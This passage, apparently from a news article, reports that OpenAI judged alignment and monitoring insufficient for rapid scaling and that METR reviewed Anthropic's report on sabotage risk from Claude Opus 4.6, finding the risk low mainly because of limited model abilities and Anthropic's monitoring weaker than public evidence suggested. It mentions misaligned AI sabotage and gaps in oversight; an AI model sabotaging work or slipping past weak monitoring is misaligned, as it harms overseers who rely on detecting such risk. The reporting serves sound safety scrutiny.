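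OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in September, writing that alignment and monitoring were not good enough for AI companies to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*.

METR's assessment of Anthropic raises the same concern that safeguards lag behind abilities. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In a review of that rating published on October 20, METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

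METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's assessment covered the period up to July 15, and METR's trend implied that time horizons had grown by another 85% by the day it published its review.
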